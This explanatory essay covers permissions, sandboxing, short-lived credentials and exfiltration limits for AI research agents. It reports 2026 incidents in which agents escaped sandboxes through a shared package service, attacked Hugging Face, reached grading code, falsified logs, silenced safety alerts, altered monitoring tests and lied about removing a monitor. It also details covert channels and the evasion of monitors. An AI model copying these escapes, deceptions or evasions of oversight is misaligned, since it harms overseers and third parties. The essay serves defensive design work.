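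| Permission | Misuse it allows | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit jobs | Running a forbidden experiment, or a copy of a model that nobody knows about | Researchers and agents submit; the scheduler's operators decide what it accepts |
| Use accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) | Doing unapproved work inside an approved job | Whoever manages the compute budget |
| Read checkpoints | Copying the weights | The team responsible for the model |
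| Write checkpoints | Replacing a model that others rely on | Each job, in its own folder; a small release team for shared models |
| Open network connections | Sending out data, or attacking other systems | Network security staff |
| Change evaluation settings | Making a model look safer or more capable, or turning off safeguards | The evaluation's owner, before the run starts |
| Read or edit grading code | Finding the answers, or awarding undeserved scores | The evaluation's owner |
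| Write logs | Hiding what a job did | Jobs add entries; nobody edits or deletes them |
| Change monitoring settings | Running unobserved | Security staff, never the person or agent under observation |

A compute quota limits how much work a job can do but not what kind. If a GPU running a small model writes 1,000 tokens a second, a job with 100 GPU-hours to spare could write 360 million tokens for an unapproved purpose. Quotas also must allow for the heaviest legitimate users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 320 GPUs all day. A company that allowed everyone that much compute would have trouble noticing a hidden job, so it should set quotas per task rather than per person.

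A job that can read a checkpoint has access to the raw weights. If a job can overwrite the checkpoint that other teams start from, it can pass a hidden behaviour on to every model they build from it. Jobs should therefore save checkpoints under new names in their own folders, and the scheduler should not load a shared model if its cryptographic fingerprint has changed. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when a program loads the checkpoint, so the company should accept only formats that store plain numbers.

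Evaluation settings can change a result as much as a better model would. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts. If the settings allow ten attempts instead of one and count any success, the score rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The settings also determine which safeguards are on. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task during a cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products instead of the lighter versions used in research.

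Code that grades answers needs particular care in reinforcement learning because the grade is also the training signal. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent managed to write files into the environment that held the library, copied the original into its answer and received a reward, which made it more likely to do the same again. A grader should run on a separate machine that receives the finished answer and returns only a score.

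### How a sandbox confines a job

A sandbox is a closed environment for running code that the company doesn't fully trust. Suppose a research agent needs to test whether a new loss function makes a small open model less prone to flattery.

1. The agent submits its program, names the model and the dataset, and asks for eight GPU-hours.
2. The scheduler checks the request against the agent's grant and starts a fresh virtual machine with monitoring already attached.
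3. The job gets an identity of its own, with short-lived credentials that cover only this work. It does not inherit the agent's credentials.
4. The model, the dataset and the necessary software appear as read-only folders.
5. The network is off, so the job can't reach the internet or other jobs.
6. The scheduler stops the job once it has used eight GPU-hours.
7. The job leaves its results in one output folder. The system checks their size and type, passes them to the agent and deletes the virtual machine.

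The separate identity lets the logs show which job did what. It also limits the damage if the program is malicious, since the job can't use permissions the agent holds for other work.

The sandbox's strength depends on what separates the job from the rest of the machine. Ordinary processes on one operating system have separate memory but can often access many of the same files and network connections. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network. But all the containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in it can let code escape from any of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart.

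A job with full control of its virtual machine can rewrite any firewall rules inside it, so the company has to enforce its network rules somewhere the job can't reach. OpenAI's new design enforces them both at the edge of the sandbox and around the whole cluster (a connected group of machines), so that the network stays restricted if one layer fails.

Agents are harder to confine than the jobs they submit. A training job can run without any connections, but an agent may need to look things up, install software and read earlier results. Every service it uses for this is a possible way out. In their draft security standard, Thiergart and colleagues accept some of this risk by putting AI-written experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclave.

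### Shared accelerators and shared storage

Companies often give a virtual machine direct control of a whole GPU for speed. If nothing clears the GPU's memory between jobs, the next job may be able to read activations or weights left by the previous one. Jobs that share a GPU at the same time also affect each other's speed, so one can signal to another by alternating between heavy and light work. Some GPUs can be divided into partitions with separate memory, which reduces both problems. Running one job per GPU and wiping the memory afterwards is safer still, but it wastes expensive hardware on jobs too small to fill it.

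Large training runs spread a model across many machines joined by special high-speed links. Traffic on those links may bypass the ordinary firewall. If it does, the sandbox has to enclose the whole group, and nothing inside the group protects one part of the job from another.

Shared storage is probably the more serious weakness, because exploiting it takes no unusual skill. Two jobs with no network connection can exchange messages if both can write to the same folder. Even empty files can carry data in their names. Most Linux systems allow names up to 255 bytes long, so 4,000 empty files can hold about a megabyte.

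A cache is a less obvious kind of shared storage. When a job installs a software package, an internal package service typically downloads it once and keeps a copy for later requests. Other jobs may be able to see traces of that request, so a job with permission to install software may also be able to send them messages, even though that permission might be listed as read-only. A company can avoid the problem by giving each job its own cache or a fixed set of packages.

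### The incidents of July 2026

According to OpenAI's technical report, each training or test run in the company's research environment had its own container, whose network the company controlled separately. But many jobs used a shared package service with the same credential. In May 2026, an agent in training left a note on the service asking for a file it couldn't reach: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The shared credential allowed this, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw.

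In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the test but advised that it did not need to stop. On July 4 the service broke down under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new jobs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

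A day later, agents started another message board on the package service. Posting required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so agents could still post after the shared credential was removed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened up to July 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

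The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and they downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

The July 19 activity targeted OpenAI's infrastructure, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation. The technical report describes agents that took over a host machine and moved through the connected environment. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to become administrators again. According to another OpenAI account, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents used other agents' work to reach research computers and the grading system.

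| Boundary | What it should have ensured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between agents | Agents worked alone | About 1,200 communicated |
| Between the sandbox and the internet | Agents got software only through internal copies | Agents reached the internet through the package service |
| Between users and administrators of the package service | Agents could only install software | Agents became administrators in June and again in July |
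| Between the sandbox and its host | Code stayed inside | Agents took control of host machines |
| Between a host and the cluster | One compromised machine stayed contained | Agents became cluster administrators and obtained access tokens for other internal systems |
| Between agents and research computers | Agents ran commands only in their sandboxes | Five agents ran commands on research computers |
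| Between an evaluation and its grader | Agents submitted answers and received scores | The five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code |

On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the package service, a trusted service that OpenAI had left connected to both sides of those controls. The separate network controls were still worth having because they stopped the first attempt.

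OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings that were supposed to prove success. They didn't use the strings because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

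If METR is right, hiding the grading code increased the agents' interest in it. A company still has to keep the code out of reach, since an agent that can read it may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. But it can explain the grading rules without revealing the answers or the code. The company should also look for tasks that nobody can complete. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

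The reports also differ on whether agents succeeded in altering logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, the network or the host should record a job's actions independently of anything the agent writes, so that investigators can compare that record with the agent's transcript.

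Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all jobs using the internal model family involved and locked down the weights. On July 29 it shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. A company could do this faster if it recorded every copy when a job created it.

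OpenAI also required virtual machines for every job in the affected research environment and removed the package service from it. According to OpenAI, its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and METR did not check it. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody did. Under the new procedure, OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

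### Running a job and configuring it

The agents in July attacked systems they had no permission to enter. In two October cases, agents changed code they were allowed to edit. Zorz (2026) describes both in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, based on OpenAI's own report.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from feedback that employees had posted on Slack, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitor in the agent's software pipeline stalled, the agent first concluded that the rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The subagent emptied the lists of people who receive alerts and changed the pipeline so that it could not save a result unless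 alerts were off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them.

In the other case, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of the software that runs models from an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the GPT-6 Astra agent handed the work to a subagent, it softened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both took that as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the GPT-6 Astra agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

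ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to October 3 and the discovery of the second to October 6. OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to test whether the models misunderstand the purpose of monitoring or have a particular tendency to evade it. The answer matters less for access control than for training, because an agent without permission to change the monitor can't turn it off for either reason.

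The agents could weaken the monitoring because its settings were in the same code as the work. The alternative is to separate permission to run a job from permission to set the conditions it runs under. An agent could then choose the program, the data and the amount of compute, while the scheduler attached the monitor to every job. The security team would control the list of people who receive alerts and the tests that check for monitoring. An agent that misreads an instruction or weakens it when passing it on, as happened in the Astra case, still can't pass on a permission it never had.

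The separation has to extend to anything a job starts. According to Zorz, OpenAI has seen several cases of an agent launching a new deployment with monitoring turned off, so that the company could still observe the original agent but not what it had launched. If the scheduler is the only way to start a job, and it gives each new job at least as much monitoring as its parent, an agent can't escape observation by starting a process elsewhere.

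OpenAI first changed Auto-Review, an AI reviewer that checks actions in its internal coding tool, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. This helps immediately, but it depends on the reviewer recognising each attempt. OpenAI also plans to require a documented case for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet the requirement. That would pass the enforcement test more easily, at least if a machine can check whether the monitor is attached.

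A strict rule can hold up research. In the Slack case, the monitor had stalled, so a scheduler that blocked unmonitored jobs would have stopped the researcher's work until somebody repaired the monitor. A company needs engineers on call who can fix monitors quickly, or researchers will press for a way to bypass them. The engineers who develop the monitors also need to change the monitors' settings, but they can work on a test copy and ask somebody else to approve changes to the real one.

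### Permissions inside AI companies

METR had looked at agents' permissions inside companies before the July incidents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February 16 to March 16. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one.

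For this assessment, METR researcher David Rein worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) lists three weaknesses that Rein found: agents had expansive permissions, some cloud jobs ran outside monitoring, and the monitors were trivial to trick. The gap in monitoring resembles the one OpenAI reported in October. Rein also found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process, which kept them from doing meaningful damage at the time.

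That reassurance no longer held by July, when OpenAI's agents were taking over production systems and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Relying on what agents can't yet do is a poor substitute for restricting their permissions.

The argument for wide permissions is that agents are useful. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If people had to approve every job, agents would spend much of their time waiting. Automatic screening like Anthropic's avoids the wait, but it has to classify each action correctly.

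But much of the useful work doesn't need the riskiest permissions. Checking on a training run, which OpenAI's agents do successfully 79% of the time, mainly requires reading logs and perhaps stopping a job. The same agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. The Astra agent was editing that kind of software when it removed the monitor. Requiring a person to approve such changes therefore holds up relatively little useful work at present. As agents improve, it will hold up more, and companies will have more reason to drop the approval unless they have moved the monitor out of the code that agents edit.

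## Expiry, withdrawal and the adding up of grants

Asking a person to approve a risky change does little good if the permission then lasts for months. With a just-in-time grant, a company gives someone permission for one task when they need it and ends it soon afterwards. The alternative is standing access, which a researcher holds every day whether or not the work requires it.

### From request to review

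Suppose an AI agent wants to train a probe on activations from a secret model. A just-in-time system might handle the grant like this:

1. The agent requests one million positions of the residual stream after layer 20, for four hours. It gives a reason, which is to test whether a probe can detect flattery.
2. A program approves the request because it falls within preset limits. A request for ten million positions would go to a person.
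3. The system issues a credential that works for 15 minutes, and only from the agent's own job.
4. The agent sends its prompts. The interface checks the credential each time and counts the positions.
5. After four hours, the system stops renewing the credential, ends the job and deletes its temporary files.
6. A reviewer compares the log with the request. If the agent used only 40,000 positions, the company can set a lower limit for similar requests.

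No machine can enforce the stated reason for access, but the reviewer can check the log against it. If an agent asks to study flattery and then sends thousands of prompts about encryption keys, the reviewer can easily spot the mismatch.

Just-in-time grants work best against somebody who takes over an account. If a researcher who needs a model for two hours a week has standing access, the permission is live for all 168 hours, and an intruder can use it whenever they break in. With just-in-time grants, an intruder who broke in at a random moment would find a live permission about 1% of the time. The intruder could file a new request, but it would leave a record and a person might review it. Just-in-time grants protect much less against a dishonest researcher, who can get the same permission as an honest one by giving a plausible reason.

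### Jobs that outlast their credentials

A 17-hour training job needs 68 credentials of 15 minutes each. The scheduler can renew them automatically while the grant is in force, so the researcher requests access only once. If the company withdraws the grant, the job loses its access within 15 minutes. A job allowed to send out 50 GB a day could send about half a gigabyte in that time, or the full 50 GB if its credential lasted 24 hours.

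Renewing a credential must not reset the agent's allowance. If each new credential in the example allowed another one million positions, the agent could read 16 million in its four hours.

Short-lived credentials also make every job depend on the service that renews them. If that service fails, jobs across the cluster lose their access within minutes, which could be very expensive for a large training run. The company could let each job finish its current step, save a checkpoint inside the boundary and wait for the service to recover. Longer-lived credentials would make these interruptions rarer, but they would also let a thief use a stolen credential for longer after access is withdrawn.

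### Credentials that holders can only narrow

Agents often pass work to subagents, which seldom need every permission their parent has. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can restrict before passing it on, without contacting the service that issued it. Recipients cannot remove the restrictions.

Macaroons use a function called HMAC, which combines a key with a message to produce a short code. Someone without the key can't feasibly produce the code or work back from the code to the key. The service has a secret key, K, and creates a credential with an identifier, id. Each restriction, or caveat, adds a link to a chain:

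s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "layer 20")

The holder receives the identifier, the two caveats and the last code, s₂. To restrict a subagent to 10,000 positions, the holder uses s₂ as the key for a third caveat and passes on the result, s₃, in place of s₂. To remove the "layer 20" caveat, somebody would need s₁, which they can't calculate from s₂ or s₃. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain and check that the final code matches. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

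In one example from the paper, an online forum is allowed to read and write items 100 to 500 in a storage service for about a week. It gives one of its users a narrower credential that covers only item 235, expires a week earlier and works from a single network address. Every caveat must hold, so the earliest expiry date always applies, as Madden also notes in *Macaroons* (2024), slides on using macaroons in practice. A subagent therefore can't extend its own access by adding a later date.

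A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that a second person has approved the request or that nobody has withdrawn the grant. Birgisson and colleagues list four ways to revoke credentials: making them very short-lived, requiring recent proof, checking a central list, and splitting a credential into parts that the holder must collect each time. Macaroons support all four, and creating one takes so little computation that services can issue macaroons that expire within seconds.

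One drawback of macaroons is that anyone who obtains a copy can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular job or machine, so an agent could post one on a message board for others to use. Another is that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, at least in the basic design. Madden adds that there is no formal standard and that few people like the most common software library.

Caveats don't limit totals by themselves, and this is the harder problem for research access. An agent with a credential for 10,000 positions could give copies to 100 subagents, and each copy would still allow 10,000 positions. The service therefore has to count all their requests against the original grant. Narrowing one credential also doesn't prevent an agent from using it alongside another.

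### Requiring two people

Thiergart and colleagues require dual authorisation, meaning approval by two authorised people, for critical operations on protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, one of the two must hold the highest clearance in the scheme. The US government guidance they build on suggests rotating the approvers so that the same pair can't easily conspire.

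Cryptography can enforce a rule that two custodians must act together. Suppose a 256-bit key decrypts a checkpoint. The company gives one custodian a string of 256 random bits, A. The other custodian receives a string B, which has a 1 wherever the key differs from A and a 0 everywhere else. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, but combining them recovers it. Splitting the key controls who can start the decryption, but the machine that combines the strings then holds the whole key, so the company has to protect that machine too.

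Two approvals help only if the approvers make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 5% of malicious requests and their errors are independent, both will approve 0.25% of them. If the approvers are two copies of the same AI model reading the same request, the figure could be close to 5%. A subagent is also a poor second approver because it may follow the main agent's instructions despite its own objections. In the October case at OpenAI, the subagent warned against silencing the safety alerts and then silenced them when the main agent told it to.

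A sensible rule is to require two people's approval to grant access to weights but let either of them withdraw it alone, because waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency.

### What is left when a grant ends

Expiry stops the credential from working. The table shows what remains of each kind of access and what the company can do about it.

| What the holder had | What survives expiry | What the company can still do |
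|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Every copy outside the company, in working order | Trace a leaked copy if it carries a watermark |
| Saved activations | Exported files, and any text or weights recoverable from them | Delete the files on its own storage |
| An adapter on the server | Nothing, if the company finds every copy | Delete the adapter and its checkpoints |
| A downloaded adapter | The file, with the model's dimensions and perhaps some training data | Refuse to load it |
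| A running job | Whatever the job has already loaded into memory | Stop the job and everything it started |
| A readable dataset | Copies and memories of it | Use different data next time |
| Test scores | Whatever they revealed about the answers | Write new questions |
| Knowledge | All of it | Restrict publication; delete an AI agent's memory and notes |

When a grant ends, the scheduler should stop every job under it, including jobs that other jobs started, before it deletes the files. Otherwise, a running job can write a new copy from memory.

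Knowledge is the hardest thing to withdraw, so organisations that handle secrets try to limit who acquires it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Details of an unreleased model go only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. METR mainly wants to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, but the policy also limits how much any one employee could deliberately reveal. A company could similarly limit what research agents learn by giving each task its own memory, which would stop one agent from gradually building up knowledge of the whole model.

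### Rate, time and the number of holders

For anything a company measures in bytes, a time limit is useful only together with a rate limit. If holder number i can send out data at a rate rᵢ for a time tᵢ, the total leak is at most

r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … + rₙtₙ

A one-hour grant with no rate limit could let its holder copy out an entire model over a fast connection, and a rate-limited grant with no end date eventually allows the same. If the company sets both limits for each holder but doesn't cap the number of holders, the total amount they can copy out has no limit.

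If a one-terabyte model compresses to 62.5 GB, one agent with a limit of 50 GB a day would need 30 hours to send it out. A hundred agents, each with its own 50 GB limit, would together need 18 minutes, and each would send 625 MB, just over 1% of its daily limit.

Shorter grants don't solve this. At the same rate, a one-hour grant lets out about 2 GB, or 3% of the compressed model. Thirty one-hour grants are enough for all of it, whether they go to one agent in succession or to 30 agents at once.

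The company therefore needs a limit on the model as well as on each holder. If no more than 50 GB a day could leave the machines that hold the weights, the hundred agents together would need the same 30 hours as one agent. With a limit of 1 GB a day, the theft would take about two months. Thiergart and colleagues apply their hardware cap to all outbound traffic from a weight enclave, which is the right place for this limit. But if a company keeps the same model in several enclaves, it has to add their caps together. It also has to count data moved on encrypted drives, which the draft standard uses for transfers too large for the capped connection.

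If Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents shared the model's allowance of 1 GB a day equally, each would get 33 KB, barely enough for one probe. Most of them presumably need nothing from the most sensitive model, so the system could instead reserve part of the allowance whenever it approves a grant. It would approve a request for 200 MB only if that much remained, and any unused part would return to the pool. Each holder would still need a limit, because otherwise one careless agent could use up the day's allowance and stop everyone else's work.

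A daily allowance resets at midnight, but a thief keeps the data already taken. As long as the weights stay the same, pieces stolen months apart can be combined. The company should therefore keep a running total of outgoing data for each model. It can't use that total as a strict limit, because honest research at 1 GB a day would pass 62.5 GB in about nine weeks. A high total could instead prompt a closer look at the outputs, for instance by rerunning some of the work to see whether the results match.

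### Permitted operations that combine

Counting bytes works for weights because bytes add up simply. A one-gigabyte output can't carry more than one gigabyte of the model, whatever operations produced it. But some grants are dangerous together because of what they contain, even if the amounts are small. Thiergart and colleagues call harmful sequences of approved operations on a chip "composition attacks", and research grants can combine in the same way.

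| One grant | Another grant | What they give together |
|---|---|---|
| Activations entering a weight matrix | Activations leaving it | The matrix |
| Activations from the holder's own prompts | Activations from private prompts | Much of the private text |
| Logits for four tokens | Logits for the rest of the vocabulary, a few at a time | The width of the model and most of what defines its output matrix |
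| An encrypted backup | A 256-bit key | The weights |
| Permission for one agent to install packages | The same permission for another agent | A message channel, if they share a package service |

Some professions already have rules for such conflicts. A consultant who has worked on one company's confidential plans may be barred from working on a competitor's. An access system could similarly stop a researcher from reading the input of a matrix after reading its output. To do this, it has to keep a record of grants that have ended, because the researcher may still have the data. Expiry should therefore end the holder's power to act without deleting the grant from the record.

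The rule also has to cover holders who might pool their data, which is difficult when the holders are agents that can find unexpected ways to communicate. The company can block the most damaging combinations by withholding one half of the pair from every holder. For example, if its interfaces never provide both a matrix's input and enough of its output, holders can't obtain that combination by pooling their data.

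Checking every combination in advance is impractical. Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy has 19 forms of access, which make 171 pairs, 969 groups of three and more than half a million combinations in all, even before counting different layers, models or amounts. Companies will probably have to offer a few fixed bundles, such as one layer plus probe training, and analyse each bundle as a whole.

### How harmless answers can reveal a database

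Research on statistical databases gives the clearest proof that answers can be safe individually but unsafe together. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database as n secret bits, such as whether each of n patients has a disease. Each query returns the number of patients in a chosen group who have the disease, with a small error added to protect the patients' privacy.

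In the simplest version of the attack, every answer is within E of the truth, and the attacker finds any list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. The attacker's count and the true count then differ by at most 2E for every group. The group of healthy patients whom the attacker has marked as ill has a true count of zero, and the attacker's count is the size of the group, so it has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the attacker has marked at most 2E ill patients as healthy, which makes at most 4E mistakes in total.

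With 1,000 patients and answers that are off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 of the patients right. A typical query covers about 500 people, and a privacy checker who saw only the answer to that query would have no reason to refuse it.

This version needs an answer for every possible group, which is far too many. Dinur and Nissim's main result is a faster algorithm that needs answers for only a moderate number of random groups. It works when the errors are well below the square root of n, which is about 32 for 1,000 patients. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, a later explanation, says that such attacks recover secret information about nearly everyone in the data and led directly to differential privacy.

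Differential privacy limits how much any answer can depend on one person. A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For a count, the usual method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the average size is 100, which hardly matters in a count of 200,000 conversations but is twice as large as a count of 50.

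The method makes it possible to keep a budget. If two answers have factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, the factor for both together is at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

so the values of ε add up. This remains true if the researcher chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, or if a different researcher asks it. A thousand answers at ε = 0.01 have a total of 10 and a factor of about 22,000, which is very little protection. A more exact theorem uses the fact that random losses partly cancel. If the company accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails, the total for the same thousand answers is about 1.8, and the factor is about 6.

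Like a limit on test scores, this budget is set per dataset. The company counts its answers to all users against it and stops answering when it runs out.

Differential privacy doesn't offer a similar budget for weights. It hides the effect of one record among many while preserving the overall pattern, but someone stealing a model wants the overall pattern and would hardly care if a few weights were wrong. Counting bytes is cruder, but it measures how much of the model someone could have taken.

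### The price of narrow grants

Dividing access into small pieces creates many requests. If 30,000 agents each made one request a day and a person took a minute to review each one, the company would need 63 reviewers working eight-hour days. Software will therefore have to approve nearly all requests, and the limits it applies will matter more than the judgement of the few people who review the rest.

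Reviewers may also stop paying attention. If malicious requests were as rare as the actions that Anthropic's automatic screen blocked in August, about one in 47,000, a reviewer who spent a minute on each request would see a malicious one about every 98 working days. Hardly anyone reads carefully under those conditions. Sending reviewers only unusual requests would help, as would mixing in some fake malicious ones to test whether reviewers notice them.

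If each request takes an hour to approve, a sensible researcher asks for access to ten layers when one would do, in case the experiment changes direction. A company can discourage this by approving small requests instantly. It can also compare what people request with what they use.

Each new interface also adds software that can be attacked. If 20 interfaces each had a 2% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, and the flaws were independent, the chance of at least one would be 33%. A flaw in a narrow interface should do less damage than a stolen account with full access, but only if the interface is isolated from other systems. The package service at OpenAI had a narrow purpose, but agents still used it to reach the internet and other internal systems. A company with a small security team may be safer with five well-tested interfaces than with 50 narrowly scoped ones.

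The main alternative is to grant more access and rely on monitoring, but the evidence for that is not encouraging. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A three-week test of Anthropic's systems in March had produced similar results. These tests show that skilled people can find vulnerabilities in a monitor, but not how often an agent would find and use one during ordinary work. The vulnerabilities matter more to a company that grants broad access, because it relies on its monitors to catch harmful actions that its permissions allow.

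### Broad access for trusted people

Narrow grants would defeat the purpose for some holders. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic wants outsiders to check its safety work without its having to publish everything involved, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It hopes to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

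EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA writes that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

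An auditor often can't name the right document before learning of it from a conversation or a log. METR's red-teamer, working inside Anthropic earlier in 2026, found that some cloud jobs ran outside monitoring. An evaluator with access only to the monitoring system would probably have missed them. Narrow grants also let the company choose what the auditor sees, and the company could leave out its worst problems without meaning to.

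Broad access is easier to justify for six named people than for thousands of agents. People work slowly, they have reputations and legal obligations, and a company can vet each of them. Using the company's own computers also makes withdrawal easier, because Anthropic can close the accounts and take back the equipment. This access requires no exemption from the limits on the model itself, since an evaluator can read internal discussions and logs while the usual cap still applies to data leaving the machines that hold the weights. Some evaluations may need more access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights.

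Granting access to outside evaluators still gives thieves another target. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

Developers have to protect what evaluators learn by controlling what gets published. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. According to Syzov, the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

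METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but the table was difficult to write because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed part of what they hid. Readers therefore have to take more of METR's conclusions on trust.

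That trust depends partly on who can end the access. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to "ongoing" access and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Gyges replies that a government regulator has powers over a bank that METR doesn't have over Anthropic.

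Gyges is right about the authority, at least under a voluntary arrangement. But the access can still be useful, because METR can publish unwelcome findings and the public would notice if it suddenly lost its access. A company should be able to cut off a researcher's account within minutes if a thief may have taken it over, but the same power would let it remove an auditor who was about to find something embarrassing. One compromise would let the company suspend any account immediately. If the account belonged to an evaluator, the company would have to disclose the suspension and restore access by a fixed date unless an independent body agreed with its reasons. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
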